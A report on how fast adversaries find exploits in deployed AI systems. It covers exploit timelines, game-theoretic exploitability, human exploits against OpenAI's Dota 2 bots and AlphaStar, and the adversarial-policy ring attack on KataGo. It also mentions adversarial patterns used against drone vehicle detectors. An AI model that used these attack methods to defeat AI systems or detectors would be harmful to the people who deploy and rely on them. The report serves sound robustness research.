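# How Quickly Adversaries Learn to Exploit a Deployed AI System

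## What is measured when an adversary learns a system

A deployed AI system is one in real use, where people its makers do not control can interact with it and study it. Examples include chatbots, fraud filters, game-playing programs on public servers and drones that steer by camera. An adversary is any person or machine that gains by making such a system fail. How fast adversaries learn is partly a question for computer security, where researchers have long recorded the dates of software flaws and their repairs, and partly one for game theory, which has an exact measure of how badly a player can lose. Armies also have records of such learning, because their opponents eventually develop countermeasures to new radars and jammers.

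Adversaries start with a large advantage because developers usually freeze a network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) after training and leave them unchanged until the next update. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) treat this as the common case in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. A frozen network remains equally vulnerable to a trick however many times it is used, whereas a human inspector who falls for it twice may grow suspicious. Meanwhile, adversaries watch the network, try things and compare notes.

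### One exploit, from discovery to repair

An imaginary customs service installs a scanner with an AI model that picks which parcels an officer should open. The adversaries are smugglers, and each parcel they send is an attempt, meaning one try against the system. (In OpenAI's public contests at the video game Dota 2, an attempt was a game, and with a chatbot it is a conversation.) If the model misses 5% of contraband at random, whatever the wrapping, a single parcel that gets through is a lucky win, and the smuggler has learned almost nothing from it.

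An exploit is a repeatable way to make the system fail. If contraband packed between two bags of frozen peas gets through three times running, luck is a poor explanation, since it would produce such a run only once in 8,000 tries. (Poor, but not impossible. If 8,000 smugglers each test a pet theory on three parcels, about one of them will come away believing in an exploit that does not exist.)

An exploit also differs from superior skill. Wang and colleagues look for a cycle in which the attacker beats the target, the target beats some ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the attacker. Their attacking program beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, but lost to human amateurs. A program that was better at Go would have beaten the amateurs too.

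The scanner enters service on day 0. On day 40 a smuggler discovers the frozen-pea trick and starts using it. By day 70 the trick is on a forum and dozens of groups have adopted it. On day 100 an officer who opens parcels at random finds one that uses it. Engineers finish retraining the model on day 114, finish testing it on day 121 and install it on the last scanner on day 135. The smugglers then begin a re-attack, a new search for exploits in a repaired system.

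| Interval | Starts with | Ends when | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first exploit | deployment, or the last update | an adversary first has a working exploit | 40 days |
| Spread time | the first exploit | many adversaries can use it | 30 days |
| Repair time | the first use of the exploit | a fix is in service | 95 days |

The owner controls only the repair time, and only part of it. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study of military AI by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, gives rough timescales: days to weeks to develop a patch, hours to distribute new software, and weeks to train people in new procedures. It lists the time to notice the attack only as "highly variable", because that depends on luck, how often anyone makes spot checks and whether statistical alerts go off. In the scanner's case, noticing took 60 of the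 95 days. Opening twice as many random parcels would save officers about a month on average, compared with the week saved if engineers worked twice as fast on the new model.

The time to first exploit and the spread time depend on what adversaries do. The system's owner can lengthen both by limiting who has access to the system or by finding its weaknesses first, but can't decide how long either will be.

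In ordinary software, these stages can be far apart. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) traces a flaw in phf, a small program that came with popular web servers. Jennifer Myers published the flaw on 5 February 1996, and within weeks several organisations had issued instructions for correcting it. In June someone released a script that let unskilled people exploit it. Break-ins did not rise sharply until August, and they continued until November 1998, more than two and a half years after the fix became available. *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, distinguishes a fix that is ready from one that is in use. When the company that makes the software also runs it, as chatbot companies do, it can put a fix into use almost as soon as the fix is ready.

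Spread should be measured as a separate interval because most of the damage may come after it. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* distinguishes private exploitation, by the discoverer and perhaps a small circle, from public exploitation by attackers in general. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reports that Bilge and Dumitraş found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

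Nobody sees the moment when an exploit first exists, so investigators infer the date from an attack or a publication. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy therefore treat each recorded date as an upper bound on the real one. If the recorded first use is later than the real one, the time to first exploit looks longer than it was and the repair time looks shorter. Averages can also mislead. Householder and colleagues, whom Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also cite, found that the median time until someone published exploit code for a flaw was 2 days, while a minority of very slow cases raised the mean to 91 days.

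### Why a strong system has exploits at all

A program that beats every human champion can still have such holes, even if its whole training consisted of contests. Many game AIs train by self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves. David Wu, KataGo's author, describes the loop in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes in a board position, suggests plausible moves and estimates who will win. A search program then plays those suggestions out several moves ahead, which yields better moves than the network gives alone. The combination plays many games against itself, training adjusts the network to predict the better moves, and the loop starts again. Because the opponent is always about equally strong, the network always has something to learn.

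Some theory supports the optimists. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, nobody can exploit a player who uses an equilibrium strategy. Real self-play has no guarantee of reaching one. In games with a rock-paper-scissors structure, the program can cycle through strategies and lose the ability to beat its own earlier versions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) both describe this failure. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that most of these cycles disappear at high levels of skill in games like Go, but Wang and colleagues found one that includes a superhuman program, which is a reason not to rely on that argument.

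The other problem with self-play is coverage, because two copies of one program produce only the positions that this program tends to enter. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimated that large ring-shaped groups of stones whose survival is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. A rule of thumb that misjudges them is still right more than 99.9% of the time, so training does very little to replace it. But an adversary builds the ring on purpose in every game. Wu was a little over 70% confident that this is broadly what went wrong in KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) also names self-play as a likely cause, because a single, identical opponent may discourage exploration.

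Strength on average and strength in the worst case are thus separate quantities, and game theorists have a measure for the latter. Exploitability is how much a system loses against the opponent best suited to beat it, compared with perfect play:

exploitability = (average payoff of perfect play) − (average payoff of the system against its best-suited opponent)

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1 point, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0. Perfect play, which chooses each move a third of the time, guarantees an average of 0. The strongest opponent against this player always chooses paper, which wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, so the player averages −0.25 a round. The player's exploitability is the gap between these two averages, 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. Ordinary results may not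 reveal it. The player breaks even against an opponent who mixes evenly, and gains 0.25 a round against one who always chooses scissors, which would be enough to come top in a league full of scissors players.

Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for a large game such as Go, which has around 10^170 decision points. Researchers instead train an opponent against the system and measure how badly the system loses, which gives a lower bound on its exploitability. A search that finds no exploit proves much less, because a better search might have found one.

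Another defect of exploitability, for this report's purposes, is that it doesn't reflect how hard a weakness is to find. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with chess. A strong program that loses to one particularly clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because the best-suited opponent beats both every time. The paper proposes measuring how hard the clever line is to find by the amount of training an opponent needs.

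### Days, attempts and computing power

Difficulty can be measured in calendar time, attempts or computing power. An owner who has to schedule updates needs calendar time, but that depends on how many people attack. If the smugglers sent 300 parcels in the 40 days before one of them thought of frozen peas, twice as many smugglers might have made the same 300 attempts in 20 days. Counting attempts allows a fairer comparison between a popular system and an obscure one, although an expert learns more from each attempt than a beginner does, and people who share notes waste fewer attempts on what has already failed. Computing power is the natural unit when a machine does the searching. A program can play far more practice games than any group of people could, and the cost of chips limits how many.

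How hard a system looks to exploit can depend on the unit of measurement. Wu published KataGo in 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals used it constantly, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weaknesses before their own attacks about three years later, in 2022. The attack that needed the least computing power took 0.13% of what was used to train KataGo, or some 20 days on a single graphics chip, but it worked only when KataGo played with little or no look-ahead search. The attack that beat KataGo at superhuman settings took 14%. A Go expert on the team then studied the game records and learned to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot by hand in more than 90% of games, so the next person who wanted to win needed some study but no computing power.

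Tseng and colleagues therefore ask separate questions about a Go program rather than giving it a single score. They ask whether it makes game-losing blunders that a human would not, and how much computing power it takes to train an adversary that beats it. They also ask, more tentatively, whether the program can overcome a weakness by computing for longer during play.

### What the adversary can get hold of

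Any of these figures means little without a statement of what the adversary had to work with. There are roughly three levels of access:

- Only meeting the system. The adversary plays it, sends it parcels or types messages to it, and sees what comes back. Security researchers call this black-box access.
- Owning a copy to query. The adversary can run the system in private on any input, as often as the available computing power allows, but cannot read its insides. Wang and colleagues worked at this level and call it gray-box access.
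- Holding the internal parameters, or white-box access. The adversary can calculate from them which change to an input will push the output furthest towards an error.

Usage varies. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), applies "gray-box" to any partial knowledge, such as knowing a network's design but not its parameters.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much an attacker's level of knowledge matters, using a small image classifier that labelled 73% of pictures correctly. An attacker who knew the model's parameters cut its accuracy to 8%. One who knew neither the design nor the training data, and so trained a stand-in model on other pictures, still cut it to 18%. Keeping the model's details secret gave rather little protection here, because an attack that works on one model often works on another. They warn that they tested only one simple model and that results will vary.

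Full knowledge of a system can also help an adversary less than expected. The same researchers designed printed patterns to fool three vehicle detectors whose parameters they had. In digital tests, the patterns cut detection to nearly zero. On a real Jeep filmed from a drone, they stopped working once the drone rose above about 100 feet, too high for the camera to resolve them. Having the parameters does not give an adversary control over the drone's altitude. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists physical proximity as a separate dimension of access.

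Time is another thing to measure. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats it separately from access to the model when classifying what AI companies grant to outside testers. Two such testers, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while adversaries can keep testing a model for as long as it stays in service.

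## How human players found exploits in game AIs

Public contests between people and game-playing programs give unusually clean counts of attempts, because the company running the contest knows when the program went online, how many games people played against it and who won. The contests below involved two programs that played the video game Dota 2 and one that played StarCraft II. The players had only black-box access to the programs.

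### OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic rules of Dota 2, a game for two teams of five that start in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy base. Both bases send out a steady stream of creeps, small soldiers that no player controls. The creeps walk down three lanes towards the enemy and attack whatever they meet. Towers guard the lanes. Players collect gold from creeps and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger.

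In the one-on-one variant of Dota 2, each player controls a single hero and wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower. OpenAI trained a bot for this variant, mostly by self-play, and brought it to The International, the game's world championship, in August 2017. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the bot's results that week against six current and former professionals, who won one of their 27 games against whichever version was newest.

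Pajkatt won by buying a magic wand early. A wand gains a charge when an enemy casts a spell nearby, and its owner can spend the charges to heal. Pajkatt baited the bot into a fight, healed himself partway through and won the fight. The bot was usually very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had learned this by playing against copies of itself. Those copies could only buy from a list of a few dozen sets of items, and the list did not include an early wand. OpenAI then added it, so it is unknown whether Pajkatt could have repeated the trick ten times in a row.

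All the professionals who played OpenAI's bot on Monday thought that Sumail, a top one-on-one player, would figure out how to beat it. Arteezy predicted the same on Wednesday after losing all ten of his games. On Thursday Sumail lost all six of his games and called the bot unbeatable. He then played three games against Wednesday's version and won at least one. He may have been learning, or the extra day of training may have made Thursday's version much stronger. OpenAI changed the bot throughout the week, so it's hard to separate the two explanations.

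OpenAI also let visitors at an event play against the bot and try to win by any means they liked. The visitors played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit.

One exploit was creep pulling. A player would go to where the bot's creeps appeared, well behind its front tower, and get each new wave to chase him until dozens of creeps were following him around the map. With those creeps out of the lane, the player's own creeps met little resistance and eventually wore down the bot's tower.

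Another exploit was to start with two cheap items: an orb of venom, which slows enemies its owner hits, and a wind lace, which makes its owner run faster. A player with both was much faster than the bot and could usually get a quick first kill. The player then had to use that lead to kill the bot again.

The last exploit depended on the raze, a spell that damages a patch of ground a fixed distance from the caster. Several players killed the bot at the start of the game by landing three to five razes in quick succession. This took a lot of skill. The players who managed it were rated 6,000 to 7,000, when 58% of all players were below 3,000. Better overall play doesn't seem to explain their success, because Arteezy, rated 10,000, had lost every game against the bot.

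Creep pulling and the item trick needed much less skill than the razes. Creep pulling is a hopeless strategy in ordinary Dota, because a human opponent would respond to a player who spent the game leading creeps around the map. The bot trained against copies of itself, which had presumably never tried it. Some strange ideas failed, such as one visitor's attempt to distract the bot with a rush of couriers, the animals that carry items to heroes. The event shows that about 1,000 attempts were enough for visitors to find three kinds of exploit. OpenAI doesn't report how many games visitors won or when they first won, so the smallest number of attempts needed is unknown.

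### OpenAI Five against the internet

OpenAI Five was the successor for the full five-on-five game, though it could play only 17 of the 117 heroes. In an exhibition in August 2018, an early version chose its own heroes for two games and won both. For the third, OpenAI let the audience choose the bots' heroes, and they deliberately picked a bad set. Before play began, the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%, and it lost. An adversary who controls part of a system's set-up may be able to defeat it without finding any flaw in its behaviour.

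OpenAI Five had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years by the time it beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. OG looked for an exploit. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that the team opened with an unorthodox line-up that included Riki, a hero who can turn invisible, and another hero assigned to kill creeps before they reached the fighting. The game was competitive early on, but then the bots began to look for team fights, in which most of the ten heroes meet at once, and consistently won them.

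Two games against one team are weak evidence of what thousands of teams might find. OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that clever strategies could beat its one-on-one bot and said it did not know how far this was true of OpenAI Five. It therefore opened the program to anyone who registered for an event called the Arena, which ran for about 78 hours, from 6 p.m. Pacific time on 18 April until just before midnight on 21 April. The machine-learning blogger Irpan (2019) predicted beforehand that somebody would find a "cheese strategy", gamers' slang for a trick that wins without good play.

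Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI's bots, and that 29 teams won a total of 42 games. (WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* gives 42 as the number of winning teams, but that is probably the number of wins.) The bots did not learn during the event, so every team faced the same opponent.

GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games, six hours and nine minutes into the event. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won that game in about 45 minutes, though there were allegations of cheating. A very good team can win a game without finding anything repeatable, so this win does not establish the time to first exploit. After 1,000 games, only three teams had won. Sputnik's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 Video Game Bots Can Beat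 Top Players But Lose* (2019), published on 20 April, gave the score as 1,923 to 9, with nine different winners. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, said at that point that nobody had beaten the bots twice in a row.

By the end of the weekend, one team had won ten games in a row. Luck can't explain that, because a team with a one-in-five chance of winning each game would win ten straight only about once in ten million tries. This team had become a clear favourite against a program that beat almost everyone else.

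Reports differ on how many other teams could repeat a win. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) credits three more teams with three straight wins each, but the numbers in the paper allow at most two. Besides the team with ten wins, 28 teams shared 32 wins. If three of them had won three games each, only 23 wins would be left for the other 25 teams, each of which won at least once.

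ONE Esports, a gaming news site, describes how the ten-win team played:

- Its players split-pushed, meaning that they went down a lane to attack buildings and avoided team fights.
- They cut the bots' creeps before these could reach the human base. Dota makes buildings much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are near, a rule called backdoor protection, so the bots made little headway against the humans' buildings.
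- They used invisibility to escape ambushes and to hit buildings and run.
- They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. The bots were slow to defend their ancient, and once the way to it was clear the humans could destroy it quickly.

A week earlier, OG had also planned to use creep cutting and invisibility. Its plan failed once the bots forced team fights, whereas the team that won ten games made these tactics work while avoiding such fights. These are only two cases, and there were surely other differences, but the contrast fits Brockman's account that winning teams exploited every weakness, gradually built up resources and never gave OpenAI Five a fair fight. Berner and colleagues likewise say that the program relied heavily on large group battles. Since it trained only against current and earlier versions of itself, it probably had little practice against teams that refused to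 fight.

Some of the weaknesses came from hand-written rules, which training could not alter. These rules controlled what the heroes bought and how the courier moved. nadipity, a member of OpenAI's team who answered questions on Reddit during the event, said that similar rules decided when the bots bought wards, the items that players place on the map to see more of it. Some wards reveal invisible heroes, so the rules may have contributed to the bots' trouble with invisibility. Brockman, however, called the scripted components a clear weakness but listed invisibility separately, among the things that the program could still learn.

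OpenAI reported that its bots won 99.4% of their Arena games. That figure includes 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, sometimes right after the teams had chosen their heroes, and that OpenAI counted as wins for the bots. Without them, the bots won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or about 99.0%. Excluding the abandoned games hardly changes the win rate, but it reduces the number of attempts by 43%, which matters for any estimate of how fast the players were learning. The number of real attempts lies between the two totals, because an abandoned game should count if the team quit after half an hour of losing but not if it quit before the first creep appeared.

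Brockman concluded that nobody had found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from". Shamus Young gives a good example of such an exploit in The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI’s Machine Precision*. In 1999 Young played the shooting game Unreal Tournament against a bot on its "Godlike" setting, which had perfect aim and killed him repeatedly. Then he noticed that the bot always came for him through the same corridor. Each time he heard the far door open, he fired rockets down the corridor, and the bot ran into them. From then on Young was almost unbeatable, though his aim had not improved.

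No exploit in the Arena was that easy. The ten-win strategy needed five coordinated players to keep up an unusual style for a whole game. The 115 players who beat the bots in competitive games were already very strong, with an average rating of 6,500. During the event, Brockman asked whether people would find exploits that let even low-ranked teams win, but there is no sign that anyone did.

The narrow claim holds up. But Brockman also said that the result gave OpenAI more confidence that future AI systems could be made "robust and hard to subvert", and the ten-win team counts against that. No team had won twice in a row after more than 1,900 games, but before the 78 hours were up one team could win ten in a row. The Arena then closed, and OpenAI had no plans to keep the program public, so nobody could find out whether weaker teams would have learned the strategy in another week or whether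 someone would have found a simpler version. The Arena therefore gives some idea of how long it takes players to find a first exploit, but almost none of how long the exploit takes to spread.

### AlphaStar against MaNa

StarCraft II is a war game, usually for two players. Workers collect resources, which players use to make more workers, buildings and an army, and a player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings (Irpan, 2019). The AI company DeepMind built a program called AlphaStar to play the game. AlphaStar relied heavily on Stalkers, fast units that shoot from a distance and can make short jumps. Players usually counter Stalkers with a sturdier unit called the Immortal.

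To avoid the narrowness of plain self-play, DeepMind first trained AlphaStar on human games and then in a league of many separately trained versions of the program, some of which were trained to beat a particular rival (*AlphaStar*, 2019). In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5-0 each. In one game its Stalkers even wore down MaNa's Immortals through precise movement. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that AlphaStar could make more than 500 accurate actions a minute for several seconds of combat, and he saw no human clearly do the same.

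TLO and MaNa faced a different agent in every game, so MaNa's five defeats on 19 December were not repeated attempts against one opponent. If he noticed a weakness in one agent, he could not be sure that the next would share it, and he could not play the earlier agent again to test it.

On 24 January 2019 MaNa beat AlphaStar in a live rematch. As in December, AlphaStar built a large army and sent it across the map to finish him off. MaNa flew a couple of units into its base in a warp prism, a flying transport, and began a raid that was too small to matter much. AlphaStar could have left a few defenders behind or continued its attack, but it turned the whole army around. MaNa flew his units away when the army got home and brought them back when it set out again. He did this repeatedly while building an army strong enough to win, with Immortals at its core. One reader of *The unexpected difficulty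 of comparing AlphaStar to humans* noted that a single phoenix, a flying fighter, could have destroyed the transport. AlphaStar instead chased it with three oracles, which cannot shoot at flying units.

The trick worked on the army several times in that one game. It is much less clear whether it would have worked on the agents that beat MaNa in December, because DeepMind's January agent differed from them in two ways. It had to move a camera around, as humans do, while the December agents could see everything within sight of their units anywhere on the map. It was also a prototype with seven days of training, half as much as the December agents had.

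Korzekwa considers three explanations for the January agent's loss: the camera, the short training, and flaws that AlphaStar had all along and that MaNa had finally learned to exploit. He suspects that the first two were the main causes. The January agent seemed worse at dealing with events on opposite sides of the map and more reluctant to split its army, as one would expect if it struggled with the camera. Agents with about as much training as the January one lost 94% of their practice games to the agents that had beaten MaNa.

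On DeepMind's internal ratings, the camera version was almost as strong as the other, which suggests that the camera weakened AlphaStar only slightly. But those ratings came from games between AlphaStar agents, and if no agent in the league used a transport the way MaNa did, a weakness to such raids would not have lowered any agent's rating. Young doubted that the camera explained the loss. A rematch against one of the December agents, with the same raid, would have distinguished between the explanations far better than any rating.

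Later games gave some support to the idea that AlphaStar had a lasting flaw. From July 2019 DeepMind entered it in the ordinary online rankings in Europe, against players who had agreed to the experiment but did not know when they were facing it. Players who thought they had met it shared recordings. In these, Korzekwa saw the program trap itself in its base with its own buildings and stick with tactics that were clearly failing, mistakes he thought similar to the one MaNa had exploited. The program still won most of its games against some of the best players in Europe. Its anonymity must have helped, because a player who does not know that the opponent is a machine has no reason to test whether it will repeatedly fall for the same raid. At least one player realized only afterwards, from the recording, that he had probably been playing AlphaStar.

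### What sped discovery up

The contests differ in almost everything, so a comparison between them can't isolate any single cause.

| Contest | Games | First human win | First repeatable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals against the one-on-one bot, 2017 | 27 | on the first day | the early wand, perhaps; OpenAI fixed it |
| Visitors against the one-on-one bot, 2017 | over 1,000 | unknown | three kinds, at unknown times |
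| OpenAI Five Arena, 2019 | 7,257 (4,117 completed) | after 459 games | no team had won twice running after 1,932 games; one later won ten running |
| TLO and MaNa against AlphaStar, 2018–19 | 11 | in the 11th game | the transport raid, in one game only |

Many people could try to beat the AI at once, and a defeat took up only an evening of their time. OpenAI Five played as many as 688 games simultaneously. The first 459 games took six hours. At 45 minutes each, they would have taken two weeks if played one after another, or somewhat less allowing for the teams that quit.

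Persistence probably helped too. GamesBeat reports that the teams with at least one win won 24% of their games, which implies that they played about 175 games in total, or six per team. The average team in the Arena played 2.3. Some of that gap must be due to selection, since stronger teams had more reason to keep playing and each extra game was another chance to win.

Players also saw immediately what effect each idea had, so they could improve a half-working one within a single game. MaNa saw the army turn around and knew within seconds that the raid was worth repeating. The smuggler from the customs example learns far less when a parcel never arrives, because the scanner may have picked it out or an officer may have opened it at random.

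Arena players shared their findings on Reddit and on Discord, a chat service. One of them said the bots were "not learning, but we humans are". It is uncertain how much the posts helped, since nobody recorded whether the ten-win team had read them. The team could also have learned of creep cutting and invisibility from OG, which had tried both on a public livestream five days before the Arena opened.

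Freedom to play strangely also mattered. The visitors in 2017 were allowed to win by any means, and two of their three methods would look silly or reckless in a serious match. They also had about forty times as many games as the professionals, so their success doesn't show that amateurs are better at finding exploits. Pajkatt's wand and MaNa's raid show that professionals can find strange weaknesses quickly once they stop playing the kind of game the AI plays well.

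All of this helps more when the AI stays the same. The Arena teams could repeat whatever had worked an hour earlier because the bots had not changed. Sumail's opponent changed from day to day, and MaNa's from game to game.

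## Finding exploits by machine search and copying them by hand

A program that stays the same is also convenient to train another program against. Wang and colleagues used KataGo in this way in 2022. The Go community already knew that such programs misread ladders (long chains of forced moves that run diagonally across the board), went wrong in some complicated openings and occasionally lost to someone who copied their moves in mirror image. KataGo had extra code for ladders and extra training examples for the openings. But in three years of public use, apparently nobody had exploited the two weaknesses that the attacking programs found.

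### How the attacking program learned

The attack is a modified form of self-play:

1. One player is a frozen copy of KataGo. The other, the attacker, is a new and much smaller network whose parameters start out random. It is hopeless at first, but a random start encourages it to try strange things, whereas a copy of KataGo might just have become a slightly better Go player.
2. The attacker learns only from its own moves. In self-play a network learns from both sides' moves, since it is playing both sides. Here that would teach the attacker to imitate KataGo.
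3. When the attacker looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary program assumes that its opponent will choose the moves it would choose itself, so it would never expect KataGo to walk into a trap that it can see. The prediction leaves out KataGo's own look-ahead, because simulating that in full would multiply the cost by the number of positions KataGo examines.
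4. The attacker moves up through stronger opponents. It starts against an early snapshot of KataGo and goes on to a later one whenever it wins more than half its games. Once it can beat the newest snapshot, KataGo gets to examine 2 positions a move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072.

The gradual rise in difficulty matters because a program that loses every game has little to learn from. Timbers and colleagues had run into this problem with a similar method, approximate best response. (In game theory, a "best response" is the best-suited opponent in the definition of exploitability.) They trained attackers against their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for board games, using 68 specialised AI chips for a day. In chess, the attacker learned to beat a snapshot from early in AlphaZero's training but failed against every snapshot with at least twice as much training.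 Timbers and colleagues think it never found a first way to win, so its failure is weak evidence that the later snapshots were safe.

Wang and colleagues could start against weak, early versions of KataGo because its developers publish snapshots from the whole training run. A company that keeps its early versions private at least forces an adversary to start another way.

### Early passes and rings of stones

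A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker claimed one corner of the board and scattered stones over the rest. KataGo's network then estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and passed, and the attacker passed too. But under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it, so it lost.

Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting. Some people therefore suspected that KataGo was only following human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that it had trained under these rules and that they had switched off its options for human-style play. Timbers and colleagues' attacker had beaten AlphaZero at Go in much the same way, by steering the game into a final position whose score AlphaZero misjudged. They guess that AlphaZero had met such positions only at the very start of its training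 and had forgotten their outcomes.

The passing trick stopped working once KataGo examined 32 positions a move, and when Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all of its games. They then ran the search again with the ban in place, and it produced a second attacker with a much more serious exploit.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second attacker begins by placing a few stones that look certain to be captured. KataGo surrounds them with a connected ring of stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker builds a looser wall around the ring, which is then trapped between the attacker's stones inside and outside it. A simple move would usually still save the ring, but KataGo plays elsewhere, and the attacker fills in the last empty points and captures the whole ring. Most of the wins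 in the sample games on the project's page *Adversarial policies in Go* were by more than 100 points.

The team's Go expert analysed one game in detail. The attacker placed its bait on move 20 and began the encirclement on move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, and the expert thought even someone with only a few months' experience might have seen how. In games like this, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

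Wu suspects that the network estimates a group's safety by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, the information returns to where it started. If the network does not detect the repetition, it will count the same empty points several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical boards, with a stone or two changed to break the ring in one of them. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently, although the real situation barely differed. The ring shape is therefore clearly part of the problem, but the double counting remains a hypothesis.

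### What the search cost

Wang and colleagues measured computing power in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one day of computing on a single V100 graphics chip. Training KataGo itself took at least 15,881 GPU-days.

| Attacker | GPU-days | Share of KataGo's training | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing trick | 20.4 | 0.13% | no look-ahead | 99.9% |
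| Ring, partly trained | 750 | 4.7% | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring, partly trained | 1,206 | 7.6% | 4,096 | 94% |
| Ring, fully trained | 2,223 | 14% | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring, fully trained | 2,223 | 14% | 1 million | 82% |
| Ring, fully trained | 2,223 | 14% | 10 million | 72% |

(The partly trained attackers faced KataGo with the ban on early passing. The fully trained one won 96% under the ban.)

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman when it examines a little over 128 positions a move. Examining ten million takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. KataGo's 72% loss rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be between about 58% and 84%, but even 58% is terrible for a program that no human can normally beat. Still more computing would not have helped. When the team went back to five positions where KataGo had missed its last chance to win and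 let it examine a billion positions in each, it chose a losing move every time.

Look-ahead did increase the computing power needed for the attack. The ring attacker needed about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had trained on, but it used 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training because KataGo examined thousands of positions per move in each game.

Success against these stronger settings also came late. After 220 million training steps, the attacker was reliably beating KataGo without look-ahead by luring it into overextending large groups, but it won almost no games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move. At around 270 million steps, the attacker switched mostly to rings. It began to win consistently against stronger settings only towards 500 million steps, once it had learned to build traps that took more moves to close. The final version was trained for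 545 million steps. If the team had run out of money halfway, it could easily have concluded that look-ahead made KataGo safe.

### A person learns the trick

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat the ring attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play the attacker for a month on KGS, an online Go server. It played over 2,300 games there and ranked at about novice level.

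Kellin Pelrine was the Go expert who learned the trick from the attacker's game records. According to the team's page *Human games*, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on KGS. The trick worked in the fifteenth game too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win anyway. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top professional would almost never lose to any human or machine.

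Pelrine's version of the trick has the same stages as the machine's. The player sets up a small group for the program to surround, encircles the resulting ring and makes the capture certain before the program responds. Meanwhile, the player has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Mezha.Media, relaying a Financial Times interview, quotes Pelrine calling the method "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. Nobody seems to have recorded how many hours it took. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* notes that Pelrine was already a strong player, so these results don't show that a beginner could do the same.

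Other people have since used the trick against the Go programs KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022, but Tseng and colleagues could still beat later versions with new ring attacks. Adam Gleave, who led the research, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that the team had started to call such programs "typically superhuman".

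The attacking program itself did much worse against other programs than its 97% win rate against KataGo. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Those results are still remarkable by human standards, since the best players almost never beat either program. The attacker plans its moves by predicting how KataGo would reply, so its predictions are often wrong when it plays another program.

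Pelrine won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero. The comparison with the machine's 6.1% is rough, because nine games is a small sample and Leela Zero examined up to 40,000 positions a move against the machine but only 4,096 against Pelrine. But Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 positions a move, so the weaker setting probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The more important difference is that Pelrine understood the trick and could adapt it when the opponent did something unexpected.

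An owner who tests a system by running someone else's unmodified attack program against it may greatly underestimate the danger. Wang and colleagues point out that an adversary could develop an attack on a program that anyone can download, then use the attack on a program they can only play against.

### Why three years of use had not revealed it

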